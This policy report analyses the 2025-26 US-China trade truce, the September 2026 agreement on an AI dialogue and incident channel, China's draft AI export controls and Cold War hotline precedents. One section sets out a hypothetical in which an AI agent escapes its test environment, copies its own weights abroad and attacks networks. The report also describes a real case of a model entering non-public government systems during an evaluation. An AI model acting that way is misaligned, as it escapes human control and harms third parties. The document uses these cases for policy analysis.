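Trade officials settled the outline in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi confirmed it on 30 October at a meeting in Busan, South Korea. The fullest American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The table combines it with Chinese announcements about tariffs and dates, reported in The Star's *China, US agree to extend trade truce for one year* (2025) and GPS Daily's *China extends suspension of extra tariffs on US goods*.

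| Subject | What Washington agreed to do | What Beijing agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Take 10 points off the tariff it had imposed over fentanyl; keep the 24 points from April suspended until 10 November 2026 | Keep its own 24 points suspended for a year; scrap levies of up to 15% on farm goods |
| Export controls | Suspend the 50% rule for a year from 10 November 2025 | Suspend the controls of 9 October for a year; issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite |
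| Shipping | Suspend its measures against Chinese shipping for a year | Suspend its countermeasures |
| Companies | No commitment | Suspend or remove penalties on US firms announced since 4 March 2025; end its investigations of US chip companies |
| Purchases | No commitment | Buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years |
| Drugs | No commitment beyond the tariff cut | Stop shipping certain chemicals used to make fentanyl to North America |

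China also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026. It had imposed the ban in response to the Biden administration's chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Gallium gives Beijing strong leverage because China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity supply.

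Washington and Beijing described parts of this deal differently, most of all over export controls. The White House said China would "effectively eliminate" its existing and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. It said the general licences would in practice remove controls that China had imposed since 2023. In the statement The Star reported, MOFCOM promised only to suspend the measures of 9 October for one year. A general licence spares a buyer from applying for each shipment, but the control stays in law and officials can decide how freely to issue licences. So if rare earths arrived slowly, Washington could call it a breach while Beijing could say it had suspended everything it had promised to.

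The accounts of the tariffs differed too. The White House wrote that China would suspend all the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since 4 March, but according to GPS Daily, China's finance ministry kept a 10% tariff on all American goods. Washington halved its fentanyl tariff, from 20% to 10%, as the lobbying firm BGR (2025) noted. *China and U.S. Agree to Pause Certain Tariffs and Export Restrictions* (Zhang and Xing, 2025) reported from MOFCOM's statement that Washington would remove "the 10% fentanyl tariff", which could suggest that the tariff would disappear.

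Trump told reporters after Busan that the two countries would renegotiate the deal every year, and expected it to be "very routinely extended", according to BGR.

### The May summit in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The results mostly added purchases and new committees to the truce. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the main Chinese commitments were to:

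- approve an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft;
- buy at least $17 billion a year of American farm products until 2028, on top of the soybeans, with a proportionate amount for the rest of 2026;
- restore access for American beef and for some poultry;
- address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium.

The last of these, a promise to "address concerns", shows that the general licences had not solved the supply problem by May. Unlike the soybean pledge, it sets no tonnage or deadline, so outsiders can't easily tell whether China has kept it.

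The presidents also announced a Board of Trade, to manage trade in goods that neither side considers sensitive, and a Board of Investment. The White House wrote in May that the presidents had "chartered" both. But MOFCOM listed establishing the boards among the things the two sides agreed to in September. The Board of Trade did not hold its first meeting, by video, until 13 November.

### The September visit and the two-month extension

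Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after four days of trade talks in New York and Washington. Most of the truce was due to expire on 10 November. As Xi arrived, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two sides had agreed to extend the truce. China's embassy did not immediately comment, and Xi did not mention a trade deal in his written statement, according to *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026).

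Beijing confirmed the extension in stages. Its official summary of the visit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), included an extension of the Kuala Lumpur outcomes but not its length. On 28 September, MOFCOM announced that the measures the two sides had suspended until 10 November would stay suspended until 10 January 2027, as Global Times' *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026) reported.

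The two-month extension is much shorter than the year agreed in Busan and doesn't fit well with Trump's description of a routine annual renewal. MOFCOM said the extension gave both sides time to assess how the other had carried out the deal, while further talks would keep conditions predictable for business, according to Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026). The ministry expected the two sides to seek a further extension before the end of the year. A short extension lets either government reconsider quickly if the other adds new restrictions, but companies can't plan a factory or a supply contract around a deadline nine weeks away.

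The other main trade result was a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of imports on each side. MOFCOM said that tariffs on around 90% of these goods would fall to most-favoured-nation rates, the ordinary rates a country charges its trading partners. Washington would lower tariffs on goods including toys, home appliances and baby products, and Beijing on farm goods, medical devices and coal. Human Events' *Trump, Xi reach $30 BILLION tariff reduction deal after summit* (2026) quoted more cautious American wording, "consensus on recommendations" for better tariff treatment, which implies that someone still had to adopt the recommendations. MOFCOM also said that the cuts would start only when both countries had completed their legal procedures.

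The trade negotiators, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, also set up the AI dialogue, so a breakdown in the trade talks could affect the AI talks.

### New friction and Cutler's warning

Several disputes arose around the September visit. In August China imposed controls on drone items bound for the United States. On 8 September three US security agencies made their accusation about the copying of American AI models. China's draft AI export controls appeared on 16 October, three weeks after Xi left Washington.

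That day, Cabral (2026), in The National article *China targets AI technology exports with new controls*, described the draft as coming while the truce was fraying. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator now at the Asia Society Policy Institute, said the draft showed how fragile the truce was and warned that Washington might soon retaliate with restrictions of its own, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

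The events of 2025 support Cutler's concern. That September, each government responded to the other's restrictions within days, and the exchange ended with the rare-earth notices. The draft also shows that the truce held back particular measures but did not stop either government from writing new ones.

But the draft is less provocative than the notices of October 2025. It would apply to all countries, whereas the drone controls were aimed at the United States. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics also pointed out in the same coverage that it would not ban most exports. Not all reporters presented the draft as a sign of worsening relations. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) noted that it came as the two countries were making progress in their talks on AI safety.

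A month later, the United States did further limit China's access to advanced AI chips, in a rule of 16 November that took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times linked the rule to the Republican defeat in the midterm elections and to a scandal over Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both of which strengthened those in Washington who wanted a harder line on China. Neither The Straits Times nor AsiaOne's report on the Shenzhen summit connected the rule to the draft, although the rule looks like the retaliation Cutler had predicted.

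### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on 19 November, talking for about an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

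The meeting produced few trade results, and the two leaders emphasised different things. Trump praised the Board of Trade for bringing "greater balance" to the relationship and promised to ask Xi to buy more from American farmers. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported an agreement to write an action plan for "strategic stability" and called in general terms for more communication on trade. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) observed that the Chinese account left out the truce, the farm purchases, rare earths and chip controls.

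The presidents did not announce another extension, so as of early December the truce is still due to expire on 10 January. AsiaOne reported that an extension would probably have to wait until the presidents' next meeting, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

Five days after Shenzhen, however, MOFCOM extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban, which was about to run out. The suspension now ends on 10 January with the rest. Beijing could have retaliated for the chip rule simply by letting the suspension lapse, so the extension is fairly strong evidence that it wanted to keep the truce. The Straits Times suggests that Xi has reason to keep relations with Washington calm until a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

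### Was the truce really fraying?

By late November 2026, China's record on its main promises was mixed, and the joint projects were moving slowly.

| Commitment | Where it stood in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspend the controls of 9 October 2025 | Still suspended, until 10 January |
| Suspend the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Extended on 24 November |
| Buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans in 2026 | On track |
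| Buy other farm products | China had delivered only a fraction |
| Relieve shortages of rare earths | Shipments far below their level before the 2025 escalation |
| Buy 200 Boeing aircraft | A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines had agreed to buy 50 |
| Set up the Board of Trade | First meeting held on 13 November |
| Cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way | Unfinished, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) |

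The farm purchases and rare earths are the best evidence for "fraying", but even there a clear breach is hard to establish. The farm pledge runs to the end of the year, and the White House gave no dollar figure for the prorated amount due in 2026. On rare earths, the two governments had never described the promise the same way. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters (in a report republished by AsiaOne) that Beijing had learned to deliver on promises "step by step". By his account, China is delaying deliberately so that it has something to offer or withhold if Washington takes a harder line.

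Whether Washington broke its side is also disputed. MOFCOM said the November chip rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures. But under the terms the White House published in 2025, the United States agreed to suspend only one export-control measure, the 50% rule, and made no promise to leave chip controls unchanged. Zhou Mi, a researcher at MOFCOM, said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and would judge the rule by its effect on Chinese companies.

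The published deal did not cover other disputes, including the accusations of copying AI models, China's controls on drone items and the status of Taiwan. The largest pending dispute for trade is an American investigation into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity under Section 301, a US law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, expects the investigation to finish by the end of the year. It could lead to new tariffs just before the truce expires, although people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that total rates would not exceed the levels agreed with China. In Congress, a senator introduced a bill in November to revoke China's normal trade status, which would do far more than reverse the truce.

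"Fraying" is therefore too strong a word for the suspensions themselves, at least on China's side, though it fits the politics around them better. Both governments still wanted the arrangement, but they were renewing it for weeks rather than years while adding new controls. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai, quoted by The Straits Times, said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

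### Did the truce forbid China to revise its technology catalogue?

No published term of the truce limits new technology controls. The 2025 terms concern the measures of 9 October 2025, retaliatory penalties imposed since March 2025, and controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. The draft deals with other fields. MOFCOM's ten outcomes and the list of eight from September 2026 don't limit new technology controls either.

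The closest term is China's promise, as reported in the White House's account of the May summit, to address American concerns about restrictions on selling rare-earth production and processing "equipment and technologies". The promise bears on the catalogue because many rare-earth technologies were listed there before October 2025. The October order on rare-earth technology rested on a separate law, so those technologies stayed in the catalogue when the order was suspended, and Washington had a reason to raise them again in May. But the promise does not cover AI, and even on rare earths it commits China only to respond to concerns.

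China's last revision of the catalogue, issued on 15 July 2025, also came during a truce, the earlier pause agreed in Geneva. Negotiators still met in Stockholm two weeks later as planned and went on to extend the pause.

The published terms may not be the whole agreement. When MOFCOM objected to the American chip rule, it cited an understanding between the two leaders rather than a written clause. If Trump and Xi reached a wider understanding against new technology controls, Washington could make the same complaint about China's draft.

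## What had Washington and Beijing agreed about AI safety?

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They did not agree to limit what any company may build or release. By mid-November neither government had published rules for the channel, so outsiders don't know which incidents it covers or who would answer a warning. A round of the dialogue was due that month, but whether it took place is unconfirmed.

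### The talks of 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to US restrictions on China's AI industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

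Biden and Xi reached one narrow agreement. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of principle, with no means of checking whether either country kept to it. It required nothing new of Washington, because the Pentagon had adopted much the same rule in 2022. It also did not cover AI systems that only advise, such as one that helps officers judge whether a radar signal is a missile, even though such advice could lead a human to a catastrophic decision.

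### How the 2026 agreement came about

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start AI talks between their governments. When asked on 7 September whether a dialogue was coming, Chinese officials said only that the two sides were in touch about AI, according to China.com.cn's *中美将举行人工智能对话* (2026).

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to He Lifeng's team on Sunday 20 September, during the Manhattan trade talks that preceded Xi's state visit. The US and China would notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted the proposal. China Daily's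 *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried the Chinese account, which called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

On 24 September a MOFCOM spokesperson said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during these trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesperson was evidently not counting the 2024 talks in Geneva, which diplomats and security officials had run. The officials who negotiate tariffs ran the 2026 talks. They meet often and have their presidents' attention, which helps to explain how a proposal became an agreement within a week. But neither the US Treasury nor MOFCOM tests AI models, so both would probably need outside specialists to judge whether an incident was serious.

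Trump and Xi wanted different things from the summit. Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) reported that before meeting Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote on social media that "Super Intelligence (SI)" would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". At the White House, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). A dialogue and a warning line were about as much as both presidents could accept, since neither measure requires a company to change anything.

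### Two versions of one agreement

The White House announced the results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own list the next day. The table compares the Chinese list that Xinhua published in English with the American wording quoted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

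| Point | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

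The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This usage is broader than that of researchers, who normally use "superintelligence" for a possible future AI that would far surpass people at almost every intellectual task. Under the researchers' definition, there might be very few SI incidents to report through the channel for now. Beijing's list uses only "artificial intelligence", so if Xi did agree to the new term, his government did not adopt it in its announcement.

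The choice of words could matter once officials define which incidents count. A software fault in a driverless taxi is an AI incident in the plain sense, but few people would call it a superintelligence incident. The difference over dates is smaller. A November meeting would have fit both versions, but an October meeting would have fit only Washington's.

Both governments wrote that they would establish the channel, so it did not yet exist when Xi left Washington. According to a separate item on military contacts at the end of China's list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Neither government has explained how that arrangement would relate to the AI channel if, for example, a military drone's software malfunctioned.

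On 28 September, after the talks, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### What each side wanted from the November round

Bessent gave the fullest American description on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit group that promotes contact between the two countries. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare good practice in two areas:

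- evaluating and testing advanced models before their release;
- keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

Bessent also said the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. But he told the audience to "harbour no illusions" about their differences, The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026) reported. In the same speech, he summed up Washington's aim towards China as "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

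EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that Washington expected to discuss the two areas, but China's public summary had not listed either of them. Testing is also hard to share, because a government that explains how it tests a model's ability to break into power stations reveals which attacks it fears and how well it can detect them. General methods, such as how to stop a model from recognising a test, would be easier to exchange.

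The state-media account Yuyuan Tantian published the nearest thing to a Chinese agenda. People involved on the Chinese side told it that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* set out three directions for the talks. The first was a shared classification of AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. The second was the incident channel, covering which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and how to deal with a country that fails to report. The third was to give China a full part in international discussion of AI and let more countries be heard.

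These were the account's own suggestions, although it had spoken to people close to the talks. They overlap with Bessent's plans mainly on the channel, but Yuyuan Tantian asked for more than Bessent had described. In the published reports, Bessent spoke of prompt warnings but not of any penalty for staying silent. Yuyuan Tantian did not list testing before release, and Bessent did not mention other countries in his reported remarks.

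### Did the November round take place?

No public report confirms that the November round was held, who attended or what it produced. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, referred the reporter to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026). This suggests that the foreign ministry, which had led for China in Geneva, was not in charge this time. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date. A week later, the Chinese news outlet Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) and still described the round as set for November.

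Officials may have talked about AI in Shenzhen without calling it a round of the dialogue. Bessent had said the presidents' meeting there on 19 November would advance the dialogue, and he travelled with Trump. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) referred to a new "Shenzhen dialogue" in its summary of the speech.

After discussing AI with Xi, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), says Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human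 control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, though it covers Xi's remarks on cooperation over drugs, illegal migration and online fraud. Beijing would have had good reason to mention the channel if the two sides had settled how it would work.

### How the incident channel would work

Bessent described the channel as a direct way for one government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident. Berkowitz noted that some people had likened it to the Cold War "red telephone", though that phrase suggests a president picking up a receiver, and Bessent's description was more ordinary. A warning would have to pass through five steps, and officials have publicly described only parts of two of them.

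| Step | What officials have said | What no public document settles |
|---|---|---|
| A government learns of the incident | Nothing | Whether developers must report to it, and how soon |
| It decides whether to send a warning | The incident should be serious and involve its own models | What "serious" means, who judges, and whether a warning is a duty or a choice |
| It sends the warning | It should do so quickly and directly | Which office sends it, within how many hours, and what it must contain |
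| The other government receives it | Nothing | Which office answers, whether anyone is on duty at night, and whether it must acknowledge the message |
| The two governments respond | Nothing | Whether they share data, help each other, or hold back from retaliation |

The first step, in which a government learns of an accident, matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Armed forces hold nuclear weapons, so a government hears of an accident from its own officers, but private companies hold most advanced AI models. A company that has lost control of a model may want to investigate, consult its lawyers and protect its share price before telling its government. That would delay any warning between Washington and Beijing, however fast the line between them.

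The second step depends on what Washington meant by "serious". In September it spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. In November Bessent spoke of a serious incident involving a country's models. That could be wider, since a model could cause great harm in hospitals without threatening national security in the usual sense. It is also narrower in one way, because it covers only the sender's own models. If a US agency saw a Chinese model behaving dangerously, it would have nothing to report, though it might well want to ask Beijing about it. Nobody has said whether a government could use the channel to ask questions.

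EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) describes a channel that "would let" a government send an alert. If the channel does only that, a country could stay silent about an incident without breaking a promise.

### An example: a model loose in a third country

Suppose an American company is testing a new agent, and it escapes its test environment. It breaks into a data centre in Brazil, copies its own weights there and uses the copy to attack other networks in the country, including one that belongs to a Chinese-owned electricity company.

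Copying weights the size of Kimi K3's, which fill 2.8 terabytes, could take about 37 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The company's engineers might see only that a great deal of data had left its network, and not whether the cause was a runaway agent, a thief or a badly configured backup. Washington would have to decide whether to warn Beijing on a suspicion. The warning may come after the attack on the electricity company if Washington waits for proof, but Beijing will learn to ignore its messages if it warns too readily.

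Washington would also have to decide how much to tell Beijing. The most useful warning would name the software flaw the agent is exploiting, so that Chinese companies could fix it. But the same flaw probably exists in American networks, and Chinese hackers could exploit it before everyone had installed the fix. A warning that leaves out the flaw would be safer but would do little to help the electricity company.

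Brazil is not part of the channel, although only Brazilian authorities could order the data centre to switch off the machines. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said it would inform a third country. If the Americans called Beijing first, China would know about a vulnerability in Brazil's networks before Brazil did.

Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe Washington's message that the attack was an accident. Its officials would see American-made software attacking a Chinese-owned company, and a government that had launched the attack on purpose might send the same message. Beijing could learn from the American company's logs how the agent escaped, but it could also learn how the company builds and tests its models. No publicly known rule or agreement requires the company to hand over the logs, and neither government has promised to wait for such evidence before it strikes back.

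A small change to the example makes it unclear who should send the warning. Suppose the agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model that a Brazilian start-up downloaded and altered, and an American security firm discovers the attack. The Chinese developer may know nothing about it. If "its own models" means models made in the country, Beijing should send the warning, but Washington has the information. If it means models that people in the country are running, neither government is responsible for sending it.

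A milder incident occurred in June 2026, when a model in an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached records tied to individual patients, EconoTimes reported. No one had intended harm, and most people would not call this a threat to American or Chinese national security. An official might still want to report it, since the next model to do the same could get further. The September agreement does not settle whether such a near miss counts.

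### Earlier crisis lines

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline carried typed messages, not calls, so each side had a precise text to translate and leaders had time to think before replying. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The Soviets could see the aircraft but not their purpose, so the message removed a possible misunderstanding. An AI warning would also have to prevent misunderstanding.

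The hotline agreement did not define which events called for a message. A second agreement, eight years later in 1971, partly did. Each side promised to notify the other at once of an accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches.

In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, which opened the following year. Their staff work around the clock, exchanging mostly routine notices in fixed formats, such as the time and area of a planned missile test. The fixed formats prevent arguments over wording, and the regular exchanges mean both offices already know how to reach each other if something goes wrong. The AI channel Bessent described is closer to these centers than to the hotline between leaders.

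In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended this link to hacking, which is closer to AI, by agreeing to use the centres for warnings about serious computer incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to complain about Russian interference in the American election. The message arrived, but Russia continued to deny responsibility, and even a reliable link can't settle who did something when one side has reason to lie.

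The record between Washington and Beijing is worse, because Beijing has sometimes not answered. The two countries opened a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in April 2001, American officials tried for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's coordinator for Asia policy, said in 2021 that when Washington had tried the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers. Beijing refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

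One common explanation is that Chinese officers are not allowed to discuss a crisis until the Communist Party leadership has decided on a position. Another is that Beijing sees crisis lines as a safety net that lets American forces operate closer to China. The second reason applies less to AI, since a runaway model would endanger Chinese networks too. The first would apply fully unless Beijing allowed a duty office to acknowledge a warning and ask technical questions without waiting for the leadership.

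AI warnings would also be harder to check than most nuclear ones. Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch, so each government knows if the other has failed to announce one. But if a Chinese or American developer quietly regained control of an escaped model, the other country might never find out, so each government would have to trust the other to report such incidents.

### The arguments for and against the channel

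Bessent's main argument for the channel is that the two countries can compete in AI and still share an interest in preventing accidents and misunderstandings. ABC News reported that the analyst George Chen also supported the proposal when Washington made it. Some analysts thought the AI talks might matter more in the long run than the summit's trade results, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026).

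Yuyuan Tantian also argues that countries that don't report incidents can't collect cases, and without cases they can't learn how the risks develop. This argument favours reporting small failures as well as disasters. Aviation safety improved in a similar way, as pilots and airlines reported near misses that investigators could study before similar problems caused crashes. But airlines share these reports partly because they gain little from a rival's crash, whereas Washington and Beijing might each gain from knowing where the other's models fail.

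Supporters of cooperation also disagree about where to start. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested beginning with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that Washington might move slowly and that California could try cooperation first to build trust. California is home to many of the leading American developers, but a state has no control over the military or intelligence agencies that would worry most about a suspected attack. Abiri thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would aim to prevent incidents as well as report them, but the talks would then cover the kind of obligation that Trump has resisted.

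Critics mostly doubt that the channel will work as it stands, and few argue that it would do harm. Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared it with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. LaRoche argued that Washington and Beijing still have no shared criteria for when to give notice or common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Chan warned that distrust could hold cooperation back. Distrust was high in September, when American agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the channel.

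LaRoche's objection is persuasive, because the Brazilian example fails on these points. But it is a reason to write the missing rules, and the Soviet precedent shows that governments can open a line of communication first and agree on the rules later. The distrust is harder to fix, because a government that suspects the other of stealing its technology will hesitate to describe how its newest model failed, and a warning without that description is much less useful.

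Each government could start with steps that need very little trust, such as naming an office, staffing it at all hours and sending test messages. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline tested it every hour, often with passages from literature, so they would know at once if it stopped working. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced such a test of the AI channel.

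## Why did the draft appear when it did?

China published the draft three weeks after agreeing to the AI dialogue and five weeks before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. But MOFCOM had been preparing export controls on AI since at least July 2026, so the September agreements can't have prompted them. The ministry calls the revision routine and says safety was its first consideration on AI. Beijing may also have wanted something to bargain with at the November meeting, or to keep foreigners from acquiring Chinese technology. Of these explanations, the last fits the draft's contents best. No official has said why the ministries chose 16 October.

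| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Meta agrees to buy Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders |
| 19 March 2026 | A Chinese journal publishes a list of 63 technologies that might merit export limits |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; Beijing prohibits the purchase of Manus |
| May | Trump and Xi agree to start government talks on AI |
| June | Washington orders Anthropic to deny foreigners its two most capable models |
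| July | News media report that Beijing is consulting AI companies about export controls |
| 25 September | The White House announces the AI dialogue and incident channel |
| 28 September | MOFCOM announces the two-month extension of the truce |
| 16 October | MOFCOM and the science ministry publish the draft |
| 15 November | The comment period ends |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

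### How routine are revisions of the catalogue?

MOFCOM calls the revision routine because it has changed the catalogue several times since 2001, CCTV News reported. Cui Fan, the Beijing trade professor who advises the ministry, made a similar case to Global Times, saying that the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and South Korea all manage technology exports and that China does so partly by adjusting its catalogue.

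The revisions have become frequent only recently. In *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025), MOFCOM listed revisions in 2008, 2020 and 2023. The July 2025 revision was therefore the fourth, which matches the count by the Japanese trade body JETRO (2025). The gaps between final versions were seven years, twelve years, three years and less than two years.

The dates of earlier drafts are a better guide to the October timing than the dates of final versions. The ministries published the draft of the 2023 revision on 30 December 2022 and the draft of the 2025 revision on 2 January 2025. At that two-year interval, the next draft would have come around the end of 2026. The October draft was about eleven weeks early, which is too small a difference to need a special explanation.

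Each of the last three revisions also came at a tense moment between Washington and Beijing.

| Revision | Main changes | Relations with Washington |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Changed 53 entries; restricted recommendation algorithms | Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business two weeks earlier |
| December 2023 | Cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, but added laser radar and human gene editing | Washington had tightened its chip controls two months earlier |
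| July 2025 | Removed three entries, added one, amended one | The tariff pause agreed in Geneva was in force |
| October 2026 (draft) | Would add 40 entries | The two sides had just extended the truce by only two months |

The 2020 revision is the clearest case of a routine procedure serving an immediate purpose. A recommendation algorithm chooses which videos a user sees next, and TikTok's was its most valuable asset. The revision added such algorithms to the restricted list, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok's to an American buyer. The entry did not mention TikTok or the United States, but within a day Cui told the official news agency Xinhua that ByteDance should consider whether to suspend its sale talks.

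The link is weaker in the later cases. Liu, in *China brings in new export controls on hi-tech products*, noted that the 2023 revision followed US chip controls, and that the ministries justified it by national security, public morality, health and the environment. Those reasons explain little about the revision, because a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) shows that they are standing grounds for control printed at the front of the catalogue. The 2023 revision also removed far more entries than it added. In 2025 the ministries dropped three entries on building technology, added one on battery materials, and amended an entry on metals to cover new methods of extracting gallium and lithium.

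China and the United States have had technology disputes nearly every month since 2020. A revision on almost any date would have fallen close to one, so the timing alone is weak evidence of a motive.

The size of the October draft is harder to call routine. It would add 40 entries to the 132 in the catalogue after the 2025 revision, and the prohibited list would grow by an even larger proportion. CSET's translation has 23 prohibited technologies, including how to make Xuan paper and fireworks, and the acupuncture points used as anaesthesia in skull surgery. The first two digits of each entry's code give the year it was added, which is 2008 for 22 of the 23. The draft would add 14 prohibitions at once, an increase of 61%. The duty to register exports before the revision is final was also new.

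MOFCOM is right that the draft names no country. MOFCOM has named countries in other orders. The law firm Han Kun (2026), in *中国出口管制的常态化演进*, cites a 2024 order on exports to the United States and a January 2026 order barring sales of dual-use goods to Japanese military users. But the 2020 case shows that neutral wording doesn't rule out a particular target. "Routine" describes how the ministries issued the draft and roughly when one was due, but it doesn't explain why they chose AI or proposed so much at once.

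### Did Beijing want something to trade in November?

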